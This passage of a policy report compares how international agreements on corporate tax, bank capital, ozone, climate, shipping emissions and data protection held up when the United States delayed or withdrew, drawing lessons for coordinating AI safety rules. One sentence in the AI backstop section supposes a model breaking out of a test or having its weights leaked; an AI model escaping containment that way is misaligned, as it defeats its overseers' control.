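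A haven might now drop its local top-up tax to attract American profits. It would lose revenue from other multinationals, whose home countries would collect the tax instead. That is a bad trade for a haven with mostly European or Asian clients, but a haven that serves mainly American companies has more reason to consider it.

### Who still applies the tax

More than 60 jurisdictions apply the minimum tax, according to a July 2026 OECD report summarized in *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. They include Britain, most of the EU, Japan, South Korea and several former havens. The EU has confirmed that the American exemption applies under its rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). China and India had not enacted the tax by the end of 2025. Their multinationals have no exemption,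 so foreign governments can still apply the backstop to them.

The OECD estimated that the global minimum tax raised an extra €79–109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of all corporate tax. It also found that companies just above the €750 million threshold paid higher effective rates than those just below it, with no visible harm to investment or employment. The comparison is a good one because the two groups are otherwise alike, but it is less informative about the biggest multinationals, which have the most to gain from shifting profit. One year may also be too short for companies to change their plans, and the figures predate the American exemption.

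Havens have done what the worked example predicts. Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in corporate tax revenue and that Ireland is also profiting. Guernsey's treasury lead told the *Financial Times* that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax.

Speck asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead. A haven could collect 15 percent and return some of it as a grant or a research credit. The January 2026 package makes this easier because, in response to the American complaint about research credits, it gave all countries broader and more generous treatment of incentives. Milin and Georges think it went further than necessary and will mostly help rich countries, since the allowance grows with payroll and factories. They still think the diluted tax is far better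 than none, and they see little desire among governments to return to unlimited competition. The limit on subsidies at least ties them to real activity, which a shell company in a haven doesn't have.

### A backstop for AI rules

A government could try to copy the backstop for AI by testing any model whose home government had not tested it. But the tax backstop raises revenue, while safety testing costs money. If the United States declines to collect 10 in tax from a group, France has a reason to collect it. To test a model that the United States declined to test, France would have to find and pay experts, and every other country could wait for its results. A fee on developers would cover the cost, but it would also give the United States another foreign charge to retaliate against.

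A tax office can collect the missing tax a year late with little harm, but nobody can go back and take a precaution after a model has broken out of a test or its weights have leaked. Automatic reporting between governments might transfer better to AI, because a government can pass on a developer's accident reports as easily as bank balances. The United States would then need to share what it learns about its own developers, but in banking it has sent back much less than it receives.

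## Bank capital rules after the American delay

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits they have left in. Suppose a bank has lent 100, using 8 of capital and 92 borrowed from depositors and others. If 5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders lose 5 and everyone else gets their money back. If 10 go bad, the capital is gone and depositors, the deposit insurance fund or taxpayers must cover the remaining 2. A capital requirement sets a minimum size for this safety margin.

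The margin makes lending more expensive. If shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors 4%, a bank with 100 of loans must earn 4.88 if it holds 8 of capital, and 5.32 if it holds 12. A bank from a country with lax rules can therefore undercut a safer rival. In theory, shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank, which would shrink the gap. In practice, capital still costs more than debt, partly because governments insure deposits, as Barr (2024) notes in *The Next Steps on Capital*, a speech he gave as head of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

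AI safety testing has similar economics, since the developer pays for it and strangers get much of the protection.

### From an Anglo-American deal to a world standard

In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay large American banks. In 1983 Congress told regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to do the same. American banks complained that Japanese rivals held much less capital. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, had been discussing common standards without reaching agreement.

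In January 1987 American and British regulators published a joint standard. They could apply it to foreign banks that wanted to expand in New York or London, which no large international bank could easily leave. Japan reached an agreement with them later that year, after winning a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital. The whole Committee approved a text in December 1987 and published it in July 1988. In Genschel and Plümper's terms, k was very small, because two countries controlled the financial centres that every other country's banks needed.

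The 1988 text required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with 100 in rich countries' government bonds (weighted at 0%), 100 in mortgages (50%) and 100 in company loans (100%) has risk-weighted assets of 150, so it needs at least 12 in capital. Most later disputes have been about the weights, especially how far banks may use their own models to calculate them.

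The Committee cannot make law, so its members, from 28 jurisdictions, agree on a text that each jurisdiction then writes into its own rules. Since 2012 regulators from other member countries have checked whether those rules match the text and published a grade. In 2014 they graded the American rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU kept the exemption for certain derivatives that had received the worst grade. So governments were already departing from Basel texts without any penalty beyond embarrassment, and the EU had departed further than the United States.

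### The American proposal shrinks

After the 2008 financial crisis the Committee wrote a much stricter standard, Basel III, and finished its last package of reforms in December 2017. The package limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. It also includes new trading rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which cover losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks trade. Members agreed to start by January 2022 and later postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic, but few met it.

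American regulators issued their first proposal in July 2023, four months after several American banks failed. It covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets and would have raised their requirements for common equity, the safest kind of capital, by 16% overall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023). The transition would have run from July 2025 to July 2028.

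Banks and some members of Congress attacked the plan, according to the Brookings Institution's *The Basel III endgame* (2024). The law firm Latham & Watkins judged 356 comment letters material and found criticism in more than 97% of them, according to *Barr Speech on the Basel Endgame* (2024). In September 2024 Barr announced a smaller version, which the agencies never formally issued. He gave up the supervision post early in 2025. President Trump chose Michelle Bowman to replace him, and she published a new proposal in March 2026.

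| Version | Change in the largest banks' common equity requirement | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% | Regulators abandoned it |
| September 2024 | +9% | Regulators announced it but never issued it |
| March 2026 | −2.4%, or −4.8% with changes to stress tests | The Federal Reserve expects a final vote in December 2026 |

PwC's *Basel III endgame* (2024) gives the 19% figure, and the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) gives the 2026 figures. In its yearly stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the result adds to the bank's capital requirement.

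The Basel part of the March 2026 proposal would still raise capital requirements by 1.4% on average for some banks, according to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*. The overall fall comes from a 3.8% cut through a separate surcharge on the largest banks, which the United States had set above the international level. Staff told the board that the proposal was stricter overall than the Basel standards. The American choice is therefore harder to classify than a plain refusal, since the proposed rule came years late and is stricter than Basel on lending but looser on trading.

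Barr, still a member of the board, voted against the proposal and counted more than 20 significant places where it was weaker than Basel. His main example was Basel's output floor, which stops a bank's own models from producing a requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If a bank only trades, and its requirement is 1,000 under the standard method and 600 under its own model, it must hold 725 under Basel but could hold 600 under the American proposal. If its model gave 1,200, it would need only 1,000 under the proposal, because the standard result becomes a ceiling. Barr feared that this could "trigger a race to the bottom on standards".

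Bowman spoke before Barr at the same meeting and defended the American departures from Basel. She said the Basel Committee lets countries adapt its recommendations, and she would question American membership if it demanded "blind adherence". She also noted that the largest American departure was a ban on banks using their own models to measure lending risk, which requires American banks to hold more capital than their foreign competitors.

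### The EU and Britain postpone

The EU put most of the package into force on 1 January 2025, when the United States had adopted none of it. The European Banking Authority had estimated that the whole package would raise banks' minimum requirements by about 8% once fully in effect in 2033. EU lawmakers had added a clause, covering only the trading rules, that let the European Commission postpone them by up to two years, or amend them for up to three, if other countries deviated significantly.

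Britain planned to start the whole package at once. Its regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expected the package to raise capital requirements for major British banks by less than 1%. The regulator had already moved the start from January 2025 to January 2026 before the delays described below.

| Decided | Postponement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EU trading rules, from January 2025 to January 2026 | The United States had not adopted the rules or said clearly when it would |
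| January 2025 | Whole British package, from January 2026 to January 2027 | Uncertainty about American timing, and British competitiveness and growth |
| June 2025 | EU trading rules, to January 2027 | Further delays in major jurisdictions |
| July 2025 | British rules on banks' own trading models, to January 2028 | Uncertainty about other countries' rules |
| June 2026 | Increases in capital under the EU trading rules, to the end of 2029 | Uncertainty and differences abroad, "particularly in the US" |

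The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that by June 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone the trading rules. It therefore let them start in January 2027 and gave banks facing higher requirements an optional multiplier to offset the increase. A bank whose trading requirement would rise from €1 billion to €1.25 billion can multiply the new figure by 0.8, which brings it back to €1 billion. A bank whose requirement falls can keep the reduction. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, had three months to object, with a possible extension of three more, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026).

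In early December 2026, none of the three jurisdictions (the United States, the EU and Britain) had the full package in force. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve the final American rule by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). She gave no new estimate of its effect on capital (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The EU was applying everything except the trading rules, and Britain was due to start in January 2027 with everything except the part on banks' own trading models.

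### How much the American delay explains

The officials who postponed the rules said they were reacting to the United States. When Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's commissioner for financial services, announced the second postponement, she said that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom" (European Commission, *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year*, 2025). She delayed the rules anyway, so that European banks would not fall behind. A year later she said that they "must be able to compete on equal terms" (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026).

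Statements like these are weaker evidence of the Commission's motive than they look. The Commission could use its power only if other countries had deviated, so it had to give that reason whatever its motive was.

The EU delayed only the rules for trading, where foreign competition is strongest, and started the lending rules on time. A European company can buy a derivative from a bank in New York about as easily as from one in Paris, but most households and small firms borrow from a bank near home. If domestic lobbying were the whole explanation for the delay, the lending rules should have started late too, since European banks also disliked many of them. Lobbying did win long transition periods for some of those rules, though.

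The American delay also made the trading rules more expensive for everyone else. Banks that want to use their own models need a record of real prices for each risk, and must hold extra capital where they lack one. The Commission explains that few data companies had developed products to fill these gaps because so few large jurisdictions had started applying the rules. Each country's delay therefore raised the cost of going ahead for the others, as in an assurance game. AI safety rules could have the same problem, since companies that test or audit models will invest less if only one government requires the work.

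Domestic pressure probably affected how far governments went. AFME, which lobbies for Europe's large trading banks, welcomed a multiplier that it said "effectively offsets increases" until 2029. American critics of the 2023 proposal had made the same argument in reverse, warning that it would weaken American banks against foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. Regulators on each side of the Atlantic could cite the other side's rules. Barr dropped one Basel rule, on loans backed by securities, from his 2024 version because several other major jurisdictions hadn't adopted it.

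Some British loosening had little to do with the United States, since it concerned lenders that hardly compete with Wall Street. In November 2026 the Bank of England proposed lower capital requirements for the largest lenders focused on the domestic market, and estimated that its wider reforms could free £175 billion for lending, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

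Other countries went ahead despite the American delay. Canada and Japan put the trading rules into force in early 2024. Switzerland started the whole package in January 2025, although UBS, its largest bank, competes directly with American banks. But in February 2025 Canada's regulator indefinitely froze the planned increases in its output floor, citing uncertainty about when other countries would act.

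The American delay probably determined when the EU postponed its trading rules and led Britain to delay its own rules by another year in January 2025, while domestic politics probably determined how generous the relief became. Both might have delayed somewhat anyway, because the rules had technical faults. For example, some trading desks failed a test of their models for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the models' quality.

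Regulators elsewhere may now copy the content of American rules as well as the timetable. The Commission planned to start work in 2026 on permanent changes that would keep European banks level with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). The American rejection of the output floor also left the EU with difficult decisions about its own (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*), as Barr had predicted. British regulators were finding it hard to keep up with American changes to the rules on trading models (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*). The copying has limits, however, as in early December the Commission was likely to drop a discount for banks that use the standard method (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

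The EU's clause on foreign deviations protected its banks but gave the United States influence over when a European law took effect. An AI law with a similar clause would let a permissive government delay strict rules abroad by doing nothing.

### The rules already in force

The postponed rules had not yet taken effect. The earlier Basel III minimums, which include common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and total capital of 8%, remain law in all three jurisdictions, along with additional buffers. EU banks have also had to report their results under the new trading rules since before those rules became binding, so supervisors can see how much capital each bank would need.

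American requirements have fallen somewhat. The Federal Reserve estimates that its changes together, including an earlier loosening of a separate limit on total borrowing, would reduce required capital by about $117 billion, or a little under 6% of the more than $2 trillion that banks hold. Its staff expect requirements to stay at least as strict as before the pandemic. Capital would also remain well above its level before the 2008 crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). In Britain, the Bank of England kept its benchmark for major banks' capital at 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

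Rules in force are harder to abandon partly because regulators must propose and defend a change, while a rule that hasn't started can lapse through repeated delay. Banks have also already raised the capital, so the rule costs them less than if they had to start from nothing. The EU has postponed its AI rules for high-risk systems before they took effect (Clancy 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

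A minimum ratio also depends on supervisors who check that a bank has valued its loans honestly. Barr told the board in March 2026 that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, a change that does not appear in any comparison of countries' capital rules.

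## Ozone and climate treaties without a major member

Countries cannot keep out each other's carbon dioxide the way they can turn dangerous ships away from their ports. A tonne of it warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so a government that cuts emissions pays the whole cost of a benefit that every country shares, including those that do nothing. AI safety partly shares this problem, because one country's safeguards also protect people in countries that require none.

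Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can make a country keep a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

### How large a group can hold

Suppose there are twenty countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, 3. A country that cuts alone loses 7. If all twenty cut, each gets 60 and pays 10, a gain of 50.

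If only three countries cut together, each gets 9 and pays 10, so they won't start. If four cut, each gets 12 and gains 2. No member gains by leaving, because the other three would then lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2.

A group of five is better for everyone but doesn't last. If one member leaves, the other four keep cutting because they still gain from it. The leaver saves 10 and loses only the 3 it gained from its own cut, so it ends up 7 better off. A group of five or more therefore holds only if a member that leaves would lose more than 7 in some other way.

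| Countries cutting | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | – | 57 |

So four countries cut and sixteen enjoy the results for free. The world as a whole gains 200 when it could have gained 1,000.

The size of the group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, which is four when the cost is 10 and the benefit is 3. If each cut gave every country only 0.6, a group of seventeen would hold together. But each cut would then be worth only 12 to the whole world and cost 10, so there would be little to gain from cooperating. Cooperation tends to be hardest where it would achieve the most. Because the size of the group depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) finds that three countries are too many for some problems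 while 200 is a small number for others.

The model is crude because its countries are identical and care only about their own payoffs, whereas real governments also answer to voters and worry about their reputations. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), real climate treaties have many more members than the two or three that studies of this kind typically predict. But a treaty can get every country to join by requiring very little. In Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, free riding then takes the form of every member doing too little.

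The remedy is to penalize countries that stay out, for example by refusing to trade with them. Suppose an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and would lose 7 by joining. With four members, it loses 4 by staying out, so it stays out. With eight members, it would lose 8, so it joins, and each new member adds to the pressure on the remaining outsiders. This is an assurance game among the joiners, and the hard part is reaching eight members.

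A country that refuses to trade usually hurts itself too, so outsiders may not believe the threat. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models sanctions on countries outside a climate agreement and finds that they increase membership, but by less when members bear half of the losses.

### The ozone treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The governments also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that had not joined. They planned to ban products made using CFCs as well, but experts decided that this was not feasible.

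The limits applied to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member that closed a factory and imported the same amount of CFCs from a non-party would therefore not have reduced its consumption.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that outsiders believed the threat of a trade ban because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have lost business without saving much ozone. Members never had to impose it. When Russia looked likely to break its limits in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that was enough.

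Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China and India stayed out because they expected to make many more refrigerators and blamed rich countries for the damage to the ozone layer. In June 1990 the members agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. South Korea, an industrial exporter with more to fear from a trade ban, joined between the two. The treaty had 163 members by the time the OECD reviewed it in the late 1990s, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified it.

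China's and India's timing suggests that the fund mattered to them, but the trade restrictions were also due to begin in 1990, so the dates can't separate the effects of the two. Barrett thinks payments alone would have achieved almost nothing. In his view, they mainly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for poorer countries' cuts. The payments also helped make the threat of trade restrictions fair, since poor countries faced a penalty only for refusing a treaty whose costs others would cover.

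Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that opened up to trade ratified the treaty's amendments faster. This fits Barrett's account, though governments that favour trade agreements may also be quicker to sign environmental ones.

A rival explanation, much of which Barrett accepts, is that the ozone problem was easy to solve. Ozone loss harms every country, mostly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost little by comparison. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the substitutes. American producers expected stricter rules at home and preferred rules that bound their foreign competitors too. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if no other country made cuts. In the worked example, this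 corresponds to a country that gains more than 10 from its own cut and therefore needs no treaty. Abiri makes a similar claim about American AI safeguards.

The rival explanation accounts well for why the United States and other rich countries started. It explains less well why poorer countries, which had more urgent uses for their money than preventing skin cancer, joined within a few years. The fund and the trade ban were probably the main reasons they did. But the United States was a member from the start, so the ban was never tested against the largest economy.

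### Kyoto after the American refusal

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12, while developing countries had no limits. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, saying it would seriously harm the American economy and citing a 95–0 Senate vote. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares this with President Reagan's praise for the ozone treaty, which the Senate had approved unanimously.

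Australia was the only other large industrialised country that followed the United States in refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and it ratified in 2007. The rest stayed in the treaty, but on easier terms. Kyoto could take effect only if countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for over a third of these emissions, so without it almost every other large emitter had to join. Canada and Japan feared that their industries would lose business to American competitors, and they demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests before they ratified. Russia, whose ratification brought the treaty into force in 2005, already had far more emission rights than it needed. Its emissions that year were nearly 29% below the level Kyoto allowed, and it could sell the surplus.

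When a group is close to its minimum size, each remaining member can bring down the agreement by leaving, so each can demand concessions for staying. One large country's refusal to join therefore loosened the rules for countries that had no intention of leaving.

Compliance was also weak. Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions in 2005 were 25% above the 1990 level, and it left the treaty in 2011. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could demand an easier target for that period or miss the target again. Canada might have struggled to meet its target anyway, because its oil industry was growing quickly. Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets for the years after 2012.

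Europe did not loosen its own climate rules in response. In 2005 the EU started its emissions trading system, which makes power stations and factories pay for permits to emit, and the fifteen countries that shared its Kyoto target met it. But the EU's conditional offers failed to persuade other countries to follow.

| Year | EU offer | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A tax on carbon and energy | Other rich countries adopt it too | They refused, and Europe dropped the tax |
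| 1997 | A 15% cut | Other rich countries match it | They refused, and Europe agreed to 8% |
| 2007 | A 30% cut by 2020, with 20% whatever others did | The United States and other rich countries match it | The EU kept to 20% |

An offer of this kind can work in an assurance game, where the other side prefers strict rules if others adopt them too. It doesn't change the policy of a government that prefers lax rules whatever others do. Only the unconditional part of the 2007 pledge survived.

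### Paris and the two American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided Kyoto's bargaining by letting each country write its own pledge, which it must update every five years. Nobody penalises a country that pledges little or misses its target. President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, President Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. No other government had withdrawn by then.

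Other countries' pledges did not collapse either. In September 2020, weeks before the first American exit took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. In December the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to 55%. Countries were more hesitant around the time of the second withdrawal. In September 2025 China offered to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute cut but smaller than many had hoped. In November 2025 EU ministers agreed to a 90% cut by 2040, but let governments meet up to five percentage points of it with credits bought abroad.

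It is hard to say how much of the hesitation the US withdrawal caused. European governments were also worried about energy prices and struggling factories, and comparing pledges before and after the withdrawal can't show what they would have promised if the United States had stayed. A country that leaves the agreement can disrupt little of it, because no country's pledge depends on another's.

That independence also weakens the agreement. Barrett tested its design in a game and concluded that it fails to assure countries that others will act, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021). His result does not depend on the US withdrawal. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argues that the first exit also damaged American credibility. But after the United States returned, the Biden administration led a global methane pledge and reached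 agreements with China, so other governments were still willing to work with the country.

### The shipping vote

The United States went further at the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, where it tried to stop other countries from cooperating. Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It set two targets, one stricter than the other, for how much greenhouse gas a large ship's fuel could produce. Ships that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", which would fund rewards for clean ships and help for developing countries.

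The United States left the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". In October, on the eve of the vote to adopt the Net-Zero Framework for shipping, it said it might use measures including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions against countries that supported the framework, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay. The proposal passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*.

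The majority of nearly four to one for the carbon price in April disappeared within six months as several countries changed position. China, India and Panama voted for the delay, S&P Global reported, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. The threats probably influenced Greece and Panama, because Greek shipowners and the Panamanian registry depend on access to American ports. They are a weaker explanation for the votes of China, which is harder to intimidate, and of oil producers, which had opposed the carbon price before any threats were made.

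The American threat punished countries for joining, unlike the trade ban in the worked example, which punished them for staying out. If joining costs an extra 3, a country that cuts pays 13 but gets only 12 in a group of four, so the smallest workable group grows to five. A large economy that retaliates in this way can stop a group from forming, which it can't do just by staying out.

In 2026 the administration tried to end consideration of the framework, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. Governments met again in London from 30 November to 4 December but did not vote on it. The chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission had reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The World Resources Institute's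 *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) noted that most countries still backed the framework's main design, including the two targets and the fund.

They approved a three-page outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how it differs from the framework.

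| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel targets | Two, with figures for 2028 to 2035 | One at first, splitting into two at an unspecified date, with no figures yet |
| A ship that misses its target | Its owner buys remedial units, which pay for the fund | Its owner may be able to invest in clean shipping projects instead, and keep the returns |
| Ships must comply from | 2028 | 2030 |

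A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. It would let a company profit from missing its target and leave less money for the small island states that had wanted a flat charge on all emissions.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a reasonable worry, since ships' flag states would have to enforce them. But delay hurts owners who ordered cleaner ships early, because they have to compete for longer with owners who didn't. Governments will discuss the new text in April 2027. The session adjourned in 2025 could resume on 15 October 2027, if members agree (The Shipping Tribune, *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*).

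Meanwhile, ships that call at European ports must still pay for emissions under the EU's trading system and meet its fuel standard, whatever flag they fly. If the IMO had adopted the framework, the EU would have had to consider changing these rules. So American opposition blocked a global rule but left in place a stricter regional one, along with the patchwork of rules that shipowners say they dislike.

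### A charge at the border

The EU has also begun to charge for emissions that happen outside its territory. A steelmaker in Germany needs permits for its emissions, while a competitor abroad may pay nothing. The EU has dealt with this by giving its own producers free permits, which weakened their reason to cut emissions. Since January 2026 its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has covered imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge will rise as the EU phases out the free permits between 2026 and 2034.

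Suppose a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions and permits cost €80 each. Once free permits have ended, a European producer pays €160, and an importer pays the same minus any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. If the producer's government charged €20 per tonne of emissions, the importer owes €120. If that government raised its price to €80, it would collect the whole €160 and the EU would collect nothing. As with the minimum tax on multinationals, a government that doesn't charge leaves the revenue to other governments.

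Barrett distinguishes such a charge from a trade ban like Montreal's. A border charge removes the advantage that foreign producers gain from lax rules, but a country can still benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. The EU's charge applies only to goods that reach Europe, so a steel company can send Europe the output of its cleanest plant and sell the rest elsewhere. Barrett also thought it nearly impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded product. The EU has made the task manageable by covering only a few basic materials and using standard estimates where a producer supplies no reliable figures. This partly solves Holzinger's problem that border inspectors can't see the factory where a product was made.

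Some governments have responded to Europe's border charge by pricing carbon themselves. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own emissions trading system. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and Britain planned a border charge of its own from 2027. China had intended for years to expand its market, so the European charge may have affected only the timing.

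Others have fought the charge. India calls it a trade barrier, and Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. The United States obtained a concession through trade talks. In a joint statement in August 2025, the European Commission promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applies the charge, though it did not exempt American goods. Two months later the EU exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes a year. It had proposed this change before the talks, and the change applied to imports from every country. It freed roughly nine in ten importers from the paperwork while keeping about 99% of the emissions within the scheme.

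## European data protection and AI rules outside Europe

Unlike steel, a website or an AI model can reach Europeans without passing through customs, so the EU's data protection and AI rules bind any company that serves people in the EU. An American firm that obeys those rules in Europe is only following the law there. The rules spread further if the firm also applies them to its customers elsewhere, or if other governments write similar laws.

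In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described an older case of strict rules spreading, which he called the California effect. California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers that wanted to sell there built cars that met its limits. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level. Vogel's explanation is partly political. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule loses little if other governments adopt it, and may gain on rivals that haven't.

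Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) and gave five conditions for it. The market must be too large for companies to leave. Officials must be able to write and enforce the rules, and politicians must want strict ones. The rules must target something that can't move away, such as consumers, because a company can move its money or legal home to avoid them. Finally, selling one strict version everywhere must be cheaper than keeping separate versions, the condition that d concerned in the worked example of the firm.

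| Condition | Data protection law (GDPR) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A market too large to leave | Yes, though some American newspapers blocked European readers | Yes for most developers so far |
| Officials who can enforce | Regulators in every member country, fines up to 4% of worldwide turnover | A small AI Office, fines up to 3% for general-purpose models |
| Strict rules | Stricter than in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law | Strict, but the EU has postponed many duties |
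| A target that can't move | Europeans stay in Europe | Users stay, but developers can train and test elsewhere |
| One version cheaper than two | Often for software, rarely for notices | Probably for a model's training and safety tests, rarely for labels |

### What the GDPR changed abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. A company may use personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent, and people can ask to see, correct or delete the data it holds about them. The law also covers foreign companies that sell nothing in the EU but track people's behaviour there.

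Microsoft responded to the GDPR by extending its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with the American company. It promised everyone the same privacy settings, but those users could no longer rely on European law to enforce the promise. Like reincorporating in Texas, the change required only paperwork.

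In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 until six months afterwards. Web pages often call on outside companies for advertising or visitor statistics, which can pass on personal data. Websites made substantially fewer of these calls after the GDPR took effect, and so did websites that it didn't bind. Less popular sites cut back most. Google lost less business than the other outside companies, so its market share rose.

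Part of this drop may have had other causes. Two months before the GDPR took effect, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, which worried people worldwide. The drop may also have been brief. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 leading websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology companies for EU visitors a week after the law took effect. That reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018.

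Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) compares American online services' privacy policies before and after the GDPR. Many of the policies gave new rights to Europeans but not to Americans. Frankenreiter found only limited evidence that the law had improved the terms offered to American customers.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Peukert and colleagues measured the software that runs on a page, and a site that removes an outside tracker for Europeans saves effort by removing it for everyone. Frankenreiter measured the promises in privacy policies, where a company can easily add a paragraph headed "For EU residents". So the GDPR probably spread much more where it was hard to maintain a separate version for Europeans.

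Governments outside Europe copied the GDPR more readily than companies applied it to customers there. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's data protection law. The EU had an incentive to offer on data protection that it lacks for AI. Companies can send Europeans' data freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission has judged that country's protection adequate, so governments have a commercial reason to come close to the European standard. Even so, some copied only part of it. California lets a company sell customers' data until they object, while the GDPR requires a legal ground first. Japan received its adequacy decision in 2019 after accepting extra rules, but those rules cover only data that comes from the EU.

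### Forecasts for the AI Act

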